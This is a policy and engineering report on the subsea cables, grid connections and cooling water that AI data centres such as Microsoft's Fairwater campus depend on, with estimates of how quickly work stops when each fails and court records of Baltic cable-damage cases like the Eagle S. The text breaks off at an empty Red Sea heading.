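# Subsea Cables, Grid Connections and Cooling as Chokepoints in the AI Supply Chain

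## What an AI data centre needs from outside its walls

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Before the AI boom, a data centre might have filled 100,000 to 300,000 square feet in a city. Fortune (2026) describes new campuses of millions of square feet, in places like the Arizona desert and Wyoming, that need hundreds of megawatts of electricity or even a gigawatt. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, equates a gigawatt with Seattle's average electricity use.

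An AI data centre needs three things from outside: network links, some of which run under the sea; a connection to the electricity grid, or a substitute for one; and a way to shed heat, often with local water. Each depends on equipment that can break and on organisations that can refuse service. This interests governments that want to steer frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) and anyone looking for something to attack. Whether the connections would serve either purpose depends on details of engineering and ownership, which are easiest to see at a particular site.

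### A campus in Wisconsin

Microsoft's Fairwater campus is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced that the first facility was fully operational, about two years after it unveiled the project, and that a second would follow in 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements to estimate the power capacity of the computing equipment at 369 megawatts now and 2,263 megawatts by mid-2028, when eleven buildings would be running. Epoch expects the second building as early as February 2027, well before Microsoft's date, so the projection may be too fast. Microsoft owns the chips, and OpenAI probably uses them too.

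To train a model, many thousands of chips work on one job for weeks or months, exchanging results continually because each needs what the others have just computed. Inference runs the finished model for users. A much smaller group of chips works out an answer to each question and sends it back. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* describes the campus as a place to train frontier models, and its layout suits that purpose. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a design for the Fairwater sites in which every chip connects to every other, and engineers put the racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) on two floors to keep the cables between them short.

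The distinction between training and inference has become somewhat less clear. Microsoft counts reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts at tasks, and synthetic data production as training, but both involve running a model to generate output, which is effectively inference.

Still, training and inference make different demands on the outside network. A training run at a single site sends most of its traffic between chips inside the building. It needs the outside network to bring in data, let engineers supervise the job and eventually carry the finished model away. Inference constantly exchanges data with the outside, though each exchange is small. Both stop without electricity and overheat without cooling, and engineers have to estimate how quickly this happens.

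### Fibre on land and under the sea

Data enters and leaves the campus as pulses of laser light in glass fibres. For a user in Milwaukee, the whole path can be on land. Microsoft also runs a private long-distance network that connects the Wisconsin campus to a sister site near Atlanta and to older supercomputers, so that a job too large for one site can run across several. The company says it added over 120,000 fibre miles across the United States in a year. Fibre miles count every strand in a cable separately, so the routes are much shorter. A training run split across sites depends on the network far more than one at a single site. Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for another two years, because individual campuses were growing fast enough to hold the largest jobs.

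According to *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026* (Miller, 2025), a conduit on land can hold thousands of fibre pairs, because power for the amplifiers that boost the light is available along the route. A subsea cable holds about 24, because its operator has to send that power across the ocean. Land networks can also reach an important site by four or five separate routes. Data centres were once drawn to places with existing fibre, but network builders now run new fibre to wherever a data centre can find power, including West Texas and Iowa.

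They can do so because distance costs little time. Epoch AI works through an example: light in fibre covers the roughly 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York in 12.5 milliseconds, and the trip to Tokyo takes about four times as long. A model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. A campus in Texas can therefore serve Tokyo almost as well as it serves Dallas, at least for chatbots and similar uses. (Driverless cars and AI-driven video games may be less forgiving.)

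A user in Tokyo served by a data centre across an ocean needs a subsea cable with a landing station at each end, the coastal building where the cable joins the land network. A campus in the Persian Gulf that sells to the wider region also depends on these cables; The Jerusalem Post describes national AI companies there that rely on them to reach their customers. Damage to a transatlantic cable might slow answers to users in Europe but would not affect a training run in Wisconsin.

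How much a cable break slows traffic depends on the spare capacity on other routes. *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions*, from the cable-mapping research firm TeleGeography, explains that most companies spread their traffic over several cables so that one break does little harm. According to TeleGeography, telecom carriers traditionally built cables as consortia, private builders joined in during the late 1990s, and the big investors of recent years are Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) lists over 60 cables in which such companies have announced a stake, up from 20 in 2017. TeleGeography's *State of the Network 2026* (2025) attributes almost three quarters of international bandwidth demand in 2024 to content and cloud networks. Several of the companies that own AI data centres therefore also own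 stakes in subsea cables, and a government that wanted to use cables against them would be dealing with the cables' owners.

A government can control which subsea cables land on its territory by requiring a licence. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has overseen cable landings since 1954 and has licensed 90 systems. It rewrote its procedures on national security grounds in *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a second order extends licensing to anyone who owns or operates the terminal equipment that sends and receives light signals at the ends of a cable.

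### The grid connection

Power companies move electricity over long distances at high voltage to waste less of it. A substation then uses transformers to bring the voltage down to a level the campus can distribute. Mount Pleasant is in eastern Wisconsin, where American Transmission Company (ATC) owns the high-voltage lines and We Energies, the local utility, sells the power. The Public Service Commission, a state regulator, decides whether ATC may build.

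The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Racine County Western Feed Project* describes a grid expansion that began when We Energies asked for capacity to serve several large new users in the area. ATC applied in July 2024 to build two substations and a set of 345-kilovolt lines, at an estimated cost of $593.8 million. The commission approved the project in May 2025, with the lines due in December 2026 and the substations in June 2028. The project is due to take almost four years from application to completion, about twice as long as Microsoft took to bring its first facility from announcement to operation.

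Microsoft says it is paying in advance for the electrical infrastructure it will use, but this does not make it the owner. The Daily Reporter (2025), a Wisconsin newspaper, cited village records showing that ATC would own and operate a 12-acre substation on the campus under an easement, a right to use Microsoft's land. According to Urban Milwaukee's *We Energies Will Spend $335 Million on Microsoft Development*, We Energies planned to spend a further $335 million on transformers, breakers and other equipment for the development.

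The commission's approval is not automatic. Elsewhere in the state, ATC wants to build more than $1.3 billion of lines and substations for a campus that Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Vantage are building at Port Washington. In 2026 the commission made ATC resubmit its application and restarted the 180-day review because the company had changed the design so often. According to Insight on Business' *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board*, only the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, could rewrite the billing rules so that other customers bear none of the cost of such lines.

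A developer can partly avoid the grid by generating power on site. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, planned to start on its own natural gas plant and add a grid connection as it grew. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus now has 824 megawatts of computing equipment. Diesel generators are common as backup but are a poor substitute for the grid because, as Epoch AI calculates, gigawatt-scale diesel generation could reach a major US air-pollution threshold within hours.

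For its Atlanta site, Microsoft chose a place with very reliable grid power and left out on-site generation and battery backup for the AI chips, which saved money and time. The company aims for 99.99 percent availability, or under an hour of downtime a year. That may well be a sensible trade-off, but it leaves the chips without backup power if the grid fails.

### Getting rid of heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kilowatts, but a rack at a Fairwater site draws about 140 and produces more heat than fans can remove. Liquid therefore flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and absorbs the heat. The heat then passes to a separate water circuit, which carries it out of the computer rooms to a chiller, a machine that works like a refrigerator.

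In evaporative cooling, the chiller passes the heat to another loop of water that runs to a tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. An air-cooled chiller instead blows outside air over its coils and evaporates no water. Microsoft says over 90 percent of the Wisconsin campus uses closed-loop cooling, in which the same liquid circulates past the chips for years. The rest uses outside air, with water on the hottest days. "Closed loop" describes only the inner circuit. The heat still has to go outside, and the Fairwater design sends it there through what Microsoft calls one of the largest chiller plants in the world. Chillers run on electricity, so the campus needs less water but more power from the grid. Designers may be able to reduce that extra demand by cooling with warm water, which ASHRAE, an engineering society, reports can work without chillers and use almost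 no water in many climates.

The campus still buys some water. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Data Centers Could Use 8.4 Million Gallons of Water Per Year* (2025) reports projections that the neighbouring city of Racine released after environmental advocates sued for them. The full campus would use 8.4 million gallons a year (about 32 million litres), and up to 702,000 gallons in a day. Twelve peak days would use the year's total, so almost all the demand falls in a few spells of hot weather, when a water system is likely to have least to spare.

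Racine's utility supplies the water because Mount Pleasant has no public water utility of its own. The village lies partly outside the Great Lakes basin, and the Great Lakes Compact, an agreement among the surrounding states, bans most transfers of lake water out of the basin. According to Wisconsin DNR's *City of Racine Diversion*, the department granted an exception in 2018 for up to 7 million gallons a day. Microsoft's projected peak use is a tenth of that. The company itself needs no such permit. The Daily Reporter (2026) cites a finding by the Center for Water Policy in Milwaukee that no data centre appears as an individual user in the Great Lakes water database, because data centres buy from local utilities. A city utility therefore has the direct say over the campus's water.

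### Chokepoints, leverage and vulnerability

A chokepoint is something that many users depend on, few parties control, and no one can quickly bypass. Leverage is the ability to change what an AI developer or a state does by granting, withholding or setting conditions on access to a chokepoint. Vulnerability is the possibility that an accident or an adversary causes serious loss through a chokepoint.

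Whether a cable route is a chokepoint depends on whose traffic it carries. The Strait of Hormuz carries less than 1 percent of international bandwidth, according to the ICPC, the cable industry's protection body. The ICPC was responding to some news coverage in 2026 that treated the strait as critical to the global internet. It also called the strait an important corridor for the Gulf states, so the strait could be a chokepoint for them without affecting a data centre in Wisconsin.

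Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Does AI work stop without this connection, and how soon?
2. How long does a bypass take, and at what cost?
3. Does one identifiable party control it?
4. Can that party withhold it from one developer without harming everyone else?

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt American data centre and estimates that a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the project's lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, about $441 million. The paper describes its conclusions as tentative, since much of the relevant data is proprietary, but the comparison suggests that a developer facing a long wait for the grid has good reason to buy expensive power elsewhere, and that whoever controls a slow connection may lose the customer.

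Control is often divided among several organisations. In Wisconsin, ATC builds the grid connection, We Energies sells the electricity and the state commission approves the project. All three are needed to complete the work, and the commission can delay it on its own.

A single developer's connection is easier to withhold at a substation that feeds only its campus than on a subsea cable that may also carry traffic for phone companies, governments and universities. Shutting down the cable would cut off all of these users. Leverage requires favourable answers to all four questions. An attacker can manage with less, because it does not need legal control and may not object to harming bystanders.

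The crossing of Egypt is a case where the same fact is an asset to one party and a danger to others. Most cables between Europe and Asia come up the Red Sea, cross Egypt by land and go back into the water at the Mediterranean. NTRA's *Submarine Cable Connectivity in Egypt* (2025), a presentation by the country's telecoms regulator, advertises the Suez corridor as "a controlled and secure passage". CSIS's *The Strategic Future of Subsea Cables*, from a Washington think tank, says the same concentration of cables arguably makes Egypt "the internet's most vulnerable place on Earth". Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, estimates that it puts 17 percent of the world's internet traffic in one country's hands, and notes that cable companies have to deal with a monopoly to get across. (CSIS uses the same number for the share of interregional capacity that a partial outage could slow, which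 is a different quantity, so the figure is best read as a rough one.)

The lack of another route gives Egypt income and bargaining power, but it also means that one accident could damage several of a network operator's cables at once. Egypt could not easily use its control against a single AI developer, because the cables carry everyone else's traffic too. Miller reports that the industry is developing land routes through Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Israel as a way around Egypt.

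## Engineering estimates of what stops when a connection is lost

Suppose a campus draws 1 gigawatt (GW) from the grid around the clock and all of it ends up as heat. That is somewhat larger than Microsoft's Atlanta site, where Epoch AI estimates the computing equipment at 636 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* allows about 200 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 1 GW supports roughly 5,100 racks, or 370,000 chips. An error of a factor of two rarely matters for the estimates below, because the times involved range from milliseconds to days.

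### Sending answers and files

Language models generate text as tokens, fragments of words that average about four characters of English. A service that streams its answers adds labels and addressing information to each token, bringing it to about 200 bytes. If the campus generates a million tokens a second, it sends about 200 million bytes a second, or 1.6 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), which two fast home broadband lines could carry.

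A million tokens a second is almost certainly too low for a campus of this size, since it would mean using 1,000 joules for each token. At 1 joule a token, the campus would produce a billion tokens a second and send 1.6 terabits per second. Epoch AI puts the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic subsea cable, at 200 terabits per second, and newer cables carry more. The campus would therefore use less than 1 percent of MAREA's capacity, and ten times as many tokens would use 8 percent.

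File transfers are also manageable. A finished model of 2 terabytes (TB) takes 160 seconds to send at 100 Gbit/s, and MAREA's full capacity could carry it in under a tenth of a second. The training text is larger but has to be sent only once. Lockwood's notes on a Microsoft model, *MAI-1*, give the main training stage as 30 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, that is 120 TB, which takes less than three hours to send at 100 Gbit/s.

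Video needs much more bandwidth. If a million people watched AI-generated video at 5 megabits per second each, the campus would send 5 terabits per second, about 2.5 percent of MAREA's capacity. A 100-petabyte archive of training video would take three months to arrive at 100 Gbit/s.

Reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between when a developer splits it between sites. One data centre updates the model while another runs it to produce attempts, so each new version has to cross the link. In a *TensorHub* (2026) test with 200 Gbit/s per machine, every chip at the far site waited 7.8 seconds for the new version. With better software, only the first two chips waited, for 2.5 seconds, and the others then copied the model locally.

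After a cable break, text needs only a sliver of whatever spare capacity is left on other routes.

### Training across several sites

The sites in a split training run usually have to exchange data over the outside network every few seconds. In data parallelism, the common way to divide the work among chips, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. After each batch, the site computes a gradient, which contains a small correction for every parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). The sites average their gradients and apply the same averaged correction to every copy. Without this step the copies would drift apart, because each would learn from only part of the data.

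The gradient exchange takes time because light needs about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of fibre and because the link has to transmit the whole gradient. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil pointed out in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that data also incurs a fixed delay whenever it passes from one cable or chip to another, and that these delays add up over long routes.

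In 2025 Epoch AI modelled a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Together the sites process 1.1 billion tokens per batch, because larger batches would barely improve each update to the model. A 100-day run would therefore need about 1.8 million batches, or one every 4.8 seconds.

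At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Sending it over links of 6 petabits per second takes 190 milliseconds, and the trip through the fibre adds 24 milliseconds. Switches add about 28 microseconds at each site, so Erdil's fixed delays hardly matter with a few dozen sites. The exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of the time per batch. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five extra days.

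Epoch AI estimated the cost of this network at $410 million, under 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Most of that is for burying fibre along highways. The network's bandwidth is 30 times what the MAREA cable can carry, so the same design across an ocean would need dozens of new cables.

Two 1 GW campuses training a more ordinary model would need less. With a trillion parameters, the gradient is 2 TB. To send it in a quarter of a second, the link must carry 64 terabits per second in each direction, about a third of MAREA's capacity. If the chips can keep computing during the exchange, the sites could spread it over the whole five seconds and would need only 3.2 terabits per second.

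Companies already do this over shorter distances. Li, Golden and colleagues report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* (2026) that Meta has run training jobs on about 100,000 chips across several buildings since its Llama 4 model. Meta keeps the heaviest communication inside each building and the buildings exchange gradients, so only 11.3 percent of the traffic crosses between them. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), about a 1 GW cluster spread over several buildings, gives capacities for the company's newer links of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, equal to 80 to 240 cables like MAREA.

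These links run over land. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* described groups of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 to 50 miles apart. Lockwood notes in *Multicluster training* that Google trained its Gemini models across several sites. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses are roughly 700 miles apart, which light in fibre covers in about 6 milliseconds. Epoch AI mentions an NVIDIA test that split a 340-billion-parameter model between data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

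Li and colleagues say Meta has to spread out over longer distances because of limits on power and the grid. A shortage of one connection can therefore create dependence on another, which also weakens whoever controls the scarce one. Epoch AI expects that utilities unwilling to supply multi-gigawatt sites would probably not hold AI back much, because a developer could ask for smaller amounts of power in many places.

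### Training with less communication

Researchers have also tried to reduce the amount of data that sites exchange. With the DiLoCo method, each site trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change to its model. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, split the model into 24 pieces and exchanged one piece per step, without making any site wait for the others. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips across the United States, about as fast as the same method ran in one place. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower. The researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a serious effort would have reserved more bandwidth in advance.

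The links in that run carried only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work. In simulation, training across eight data centres needed 0.84 Gbit/s, against 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism. An ordinary subsea cable could easily supply that. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) cites INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model trained across three continents.

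It is less clear whether this works for frontier models. Douillard and colleagues matched the quality of conventional training on models of up to nine billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), communication took only 6 percent of the time when a small model was trained across three supercomputers, but the model predicted text worse than one trained at a single site (perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2, where lower is better). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that the computing power behind such projects is growing about 20-fold a year, but that their developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount this decade.

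The effect of a lost link depends on the training method. Under data parallelism, the run halts at the next exchange, within about five seconds, until engineers remove the missing site or restore the link. Under DiLoCo, the other sites continue training. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated this on a toy model of 22,000 parameters. When each site missed 2 percent of the exchanges, the final error rose by about 0.8 percent, which is within the noise. When sites missed roughly a quarter of them, the error rose by 6.7 percent if the outages were short and 15.9 percent if they were long. These results may not carry over to large models, but a long cut plausibly does more harm than many short ones because the isolated site's copy of the model drifts further from the others.

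### Losing power

Chips store almost no energy, so if the power supply fails and nothing takes over, computing stops within a fraction of a second and the contents of the chips' memory are lost. Data centres conventionally use batteries to carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start.

Backup power becomes difficult at 1 GW. Five minutes of battery cover takes 83 megawatt-hours of storage. Diesel holds about 36 megajoules per litre, and a good generator turns perhaps 40 percent of that into electricity, so the campus would burn around 6 million litres a day, or 200 road tankers of 30,000 litres. Generators could cover an outage of a few hours, but delivering enough fuel for a week would be difficult even without air-pollution limits. These figures make Microsoft's decision to leave its Atlanta chips without backup look more reasonable.

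A training run saves copies of its state to storage at intervals, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after an interruption. If it saves one every 30 minutes and takes another 30 to restart, even a brief power cut delays it by 45 minutes on average, with 15 minutes of lost work and 30 of restarting. One such cut a week during a 100-day run would waste about 11 hours, or less than half a percent of the run.

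Training runs already lose more than that to broken equipment. Microsoft's run, on 8,192 chips at one site, did useful work 90 percent of the time, according to Lockwood's notes. Larger runs fail more often. If each of the campus's 370,000 chips failed once a year, one would fail every 85 seconds. Douillard and colleagues simulated 300,000 chips at that failure rate, which they chose for illustration. A conventional run did useful work 57 percent of the time. Automatically dropping the broken chips raised this to 80 percent, and splitting the job into eight independent groups raised it to 96 percent. Developers therefore have strong reasons to make training resilient even if no one threatens the grid.

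Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta campus cost $24.1 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, each idle hour wastes about $550,000. A one-hour power cut during a training run there would therefore cost roughly $1 million, including the restart, which is too little to change a company's plans much.

A live service loses almost no work in a power cut, because an answer takes seconds to write and the user can ask again. But the company needs somewhere else to send the question. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network, so that one can fail without the others. The service can move quickly if another zone already holds the model; otherwise, copying the 2 TB file takes at least 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. Finding spare chips is harder, since keeping 1 GW of them idle would cost about as much as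 the campus itself. A long outage is probably worse for a live service than for a training run, because users may go to a competitor.

### Losing cooling

A chip that loses its coolant but keeps its power heats up quickly. Its rate of warming is the heat it produces divided by the heat capacity of whatever absorbs that heat. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the example of a 25-kilogram module that produces 5 kilowatts of heat. With a heat capacity of 500 joules per kilogram per degree, the module warms by 0.4 degrees a second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. The example concerns data centres in space, but the same calculation applies on the ground.

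Equipment suppliers give shorter times. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) says dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in seconds, and Supermicro (2026) warns that even a small drop in pressure can slow or damage hardware within seconds. Both companies sell cooling equipment, so some scepticism is fair, but the gap is mostly due to how much metal and water each estimate includes. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models the whole server, from the chips to the copper pipes and the water in the loop. In the first moments, though, a 1-kilowatt chip heats little more than the metal plate attached to it. If the heated mass is equivalent to half a kilogram of copper, the chip warms by about 5 degrees a second and uses up a 25-degree margin in five seconds.

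Overheating chips slow down and then switch off, so the usual result is lost work rather than ruined hardware. No operator could move a large job elsewhere before the chips switch off. Operators rely on spare pumps, which need their own backup power. Bruno Berti of the data centre operator NTT said in DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* that his company had seen no major failures in its liquid-cooled sites, but that it has much less time to deal with a stoppage than it would with air cooling.

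If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water in the loop briefly delays overheating. Microsoft says the first fill of its Atlanta loop takes as much water as 20 homes use in a year, which is around 8 million litres at 300 gallons (about 1,100 litres) per home per day. In a 1 GW campus, that much water would warm by one degree every 34 seconds, or 10 degrees in about six minutes. The real time is probably shorter, because this estimate assumes that all of the water is in circulation and warms evenly.

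### Water or electricity

Evaporation removes heat well because it absorbs a lot of energy, about 2.43 megajoules per kilogram of water at the temperature of a cooling tower. If all the heat from a 1 GW campus left this way, the towers would evaporate about 411 kilograms of water a second (1,000 megajoules divided by 2.43), or about 36 million litres a day.

The campus would need to take in more water than evaporates, because evaporation leaves minerals behind and the operator has to discharge some water before they clog the equipment. If the operator lets the minerals build up to four times their level in the fresh supply, it discharges one litre for every three that evaporate, and total demand reaches about 47 million litres a day. Real towers also lose some heat by warming the air, especially in cold weather, so 36 million litres a day is towards the upper end for evaporation. Microsoft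 projects that its entire Wisconsin campus will use 32 million litres a year, which is less than either daily figure.

Dry cooling uses almost no water. *Estimating data center water use (2026)* describes one version, in which liquid enters the racks at 40 to 50 °C, leaves hotter, and passes its heat through a heat exchanger to a second closed loop. The second loop runs to coolers outside, where fans blow air over sealed pipes. The operator doesn't need a chiller at these temperatures, because liquid at 50 °C gives up its heat to air at 35 °C, but has to run one if the chips need liquid at 20 °C.

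With a fixed grid connection, any electricity the chillers use is unavailable to the chips. Suppose an air-cooled chiller on a hot day moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity. Of the campus's 1 GW, the chips could then use 800 MW and the chillers would need the other 200 MW. Saving water this way would reduce computing power by a fifth, at least on the hottest days. Warmer coolant avoids most of that loss. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* suggests that with coolant at 45 °C, chillers might run only a few days a year even in warmer climates. NVIDIA makes the chips, and it acknowledges that Phoenix is a harder case than the Scottish Highlands. Warm coolant is a drawback in an emergency because the chips start closer to their temperature limit.

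An operator that relies on evaporative cooling can store water on site. At the evaporation rate of 36 million litres a day, a tank of 10 million litres would last nearly seven hours, or about five if discharged water is included. Losing the city water supply would barely affect a dry-cooled campus.

### Which loss stops work first

Losing power is worse than losing cooling, which is worse than losing the network, at least for a training run at a single site. For a live service, losing every network link is as bad as losing power.

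| What fails | Time until work stops |
|---|---|
| Grid power, with no backup | A fraction of a second |
| Grid power, with batteries and generators | Days, if fuel keeps arriving |
| Coolant circulation | Seconds to about a minute |
| Chillers, with pumps still running | About six minutes at most |
| City water, with evaporative cooling and a large tank | Five to seven hours |
| City water, with dry cooling | Little or no effect |
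| Every network link, for a live service | At once |
| Every network link, for single-site training | Perhaps days, until the run needs new data or an engineer |
| One link, for data-parallel training between two sites | About five seconds |
| One subsea cable, for text services | Usually no stop, if other routes have spare capacity |

Estimates like these assume that one connection fails completely while everything else works. Real failures spread, because the pumps and chillers run on the same grid as the chips. They can also be partial. For example, a utility might ask a campus to use a tenth less power for an hour, and the campus could slow its chips instead of stopping them.

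The times also leave out how often each failure happens and how long a repair takes. A campus that shuts down in a second may be running again within the hour, whereas a broken transformer can take months to replace. A fast failure also does not necessarily give an outsider any control. Coolant circulation is among the quickest things to fail, but the pumps are inside the campus and belong to its operator, so a government or utility could disrupt cooling only through the campus's water or electricity supply.

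## Records of damaged cables: causes, suspects and repairs

The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC) counts 150 to 200 subsea cable faults a year worldwide, about one every two days, and attributes 70 to 80 percent of them to accidents with fishing equipment and ships' anchors, according to Scientific American's *Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*. Abrasion on the seabed and natural events such as underwater landslides cause about another 10 percent, according to *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* (2025), a report from the security company Recorded Future. The usual figure for deliberate damage is about 1 percent, or roughly two cables a year.

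That last figure is the one that matters most for sabotage, and it is also the least reliable.

### How a fault gets its cause

A cable's owner usually notices a fault when the signal weakens or stops. Equipment at the landing stations gives the approximate distance to the fault, and the owner can check which ships were passing at the time, because larger ships broadcast their positions. When a repair crew hauls up the damaged section, its condition often shows whether something crushed it, pulled it apart or wore it down. Industry totals of faults by cause are based on these judgements.

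The resulting categories describe how a cable broke, so "anchor" covers a captain who anchored in the wrong place, a rusty brake that failed in a storm, and a crew that dropped the anchor on purpose. Recording a fault as intentional requires evidence of what the people on the ship knew. Repair crews don't have that evidence, and police may need a year to collect it, if they can board the ship at all. The 1 percent figure is therefore closer to the share of faults shown to be intentional than to the share that were intentional.

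Press reports are a poor substitute because most faults never become public. Traffic moves to other routes and customers notice nothing. Recorded Future cites a count by the trade publisher SubTel Forum of 237 publicised incidents between 2015 and 2024. At the ICPC's rate, there were 1,500 to 2,000 faults in those ten years, so the public heard about perhaps one in seven. SubTel Forum's count rose from 15 incidents in 2023 to 46 in 2024. Recorded Future sees this as a sign of rising risk but says better reporting may explain some of the increase. A real rise of that size could occur without taking the number of faults outside the ICPC's range.

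Recorded Future made its own list of 44 publicly reported cases of cable damage from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The cause was unknown in 31 percent, anchor dragging in 25 percent, and an earthquake or other natural event in 16 percent. The large unknown share is not evidence of sabotage, since journalists often report damage before anyone has recovered the cable. A list of public reports also over-represents places where a broken cable is political news, and most of the argument about sabotage concerns three such places.

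### The Baltic Sea

At least 11 subsea cables were damaged in the Baltic between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to figures from the maritime analytics firm Windward in MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), a Reuters investigation. The damage came from only five or six episodes, because one dragging anchor can cross several cables.

In late 2023 two cables to Estonia failed, one from Finland and one from Sweden. C-Lion1, which connects Finland and Germany, failed in November 2024, as did a cable between Lithuania and Sweden. According to *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience*, the Chinese ship Yi Peng 3 broke C-Lion1 by dragging its anchor for more than 180 nautical miles (330 kilometres) over a day and a half. In January 2025 a cable between Sweden and Latvia broke. A Swedish prosecutor investigated and blamed a combination of weather,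 poor equipment and poor seamanship.

The best-documented case is that of the Eagle S, an oil tanker carrying cargo from the Russian port of Ust-Luga. The charges, set out in Helsinki District Court's *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025), give a timeline for 25 December 2024:

- At 12.26 pm the ship's anchor damaged EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia.
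- At 3.20 pm Finnish authorities asked the ship where its anchors were. Two officers replied that both were up and secured.
- Between 6.04 and 6.44 pm the anchor damaged four telecommunications cables, including C-Lion1, which had broken only five weeks earlier.
- At about 6.50 pm the crew raised the chain on the authorities' orders, and the anchor fell off the end of it.

The ship had dragged the anchor for about 90 kilometres. According to *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026), EstLink 2 was out of service for about six months, and its owners want about €105 million from the three officers on trial, just over half of it for repairs. Data cables are much cheaper to mend than power cables, and the telecoms company Elisa, which owned two of the broken data cables, asked for less than €300,000.

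The prosecution failed at first, for two reasons given in Helsinki District Court's summary, *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025). Criminal mischief requires serious consequences for energy supply or telecommunications, and the judges did not think Finland had suffered them. Spare capacity had kept the services running, which weakened the case. The judges accepted that a lesser charge of criminal damage could apply, but they classed the episode as an "incident of navigation" under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries can prosecute a crew for such an incident.

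Accounts of this judgment differ on intent. Reuters' *Finnish Court Dismisses Case Against Eagle S Crew* (2025) reported that prosecutors had failed to prove intent, but according to the court's summary, they never alleged that the officers had damaged the cables on purpose. The charge contains the word "intentionally", but in a weaker legal sense, alleging that the officers knew the anchor gear was in bad condition and must have considered damage certain or at least likely.

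On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal revived the case. It held that the alleged offences took place in Finland because the damage had its effects there. It accepted that the anchor might have dropped by accident, but not that this accounted for what the crew did after the false answer at 3.20 pm. The case went back to the district court for a trial on its merits, but the three officers had already left the country. The parties had until 26 October to seek leave to appeal to the Supreme Court.

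On 31 December 2025 Finland seized the Fitburg, a cargo ship sailing from St Petersburg to Israel, on suspicion of damaging cables between Helsinki and Estonia. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and a crew member to two years and ten months, according to Reuters' *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). The judges found that both men had acted intentionally. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal.

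Finnish reports of the verdict explain how the judges reached that view. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the crew had raised the anchor when the ship left port the day before. The ship then dragged the anchor's chain and shank for about 130 kilometres over several hours. Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, adds that the court found the anchor went down in Russian territorial waters. The chain crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline on the seabed but damaged only two cables, owned by Elisa and the network operator Arelion. The two men must pay about €1.9 million for surveys and repairs.

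### The Red Sea

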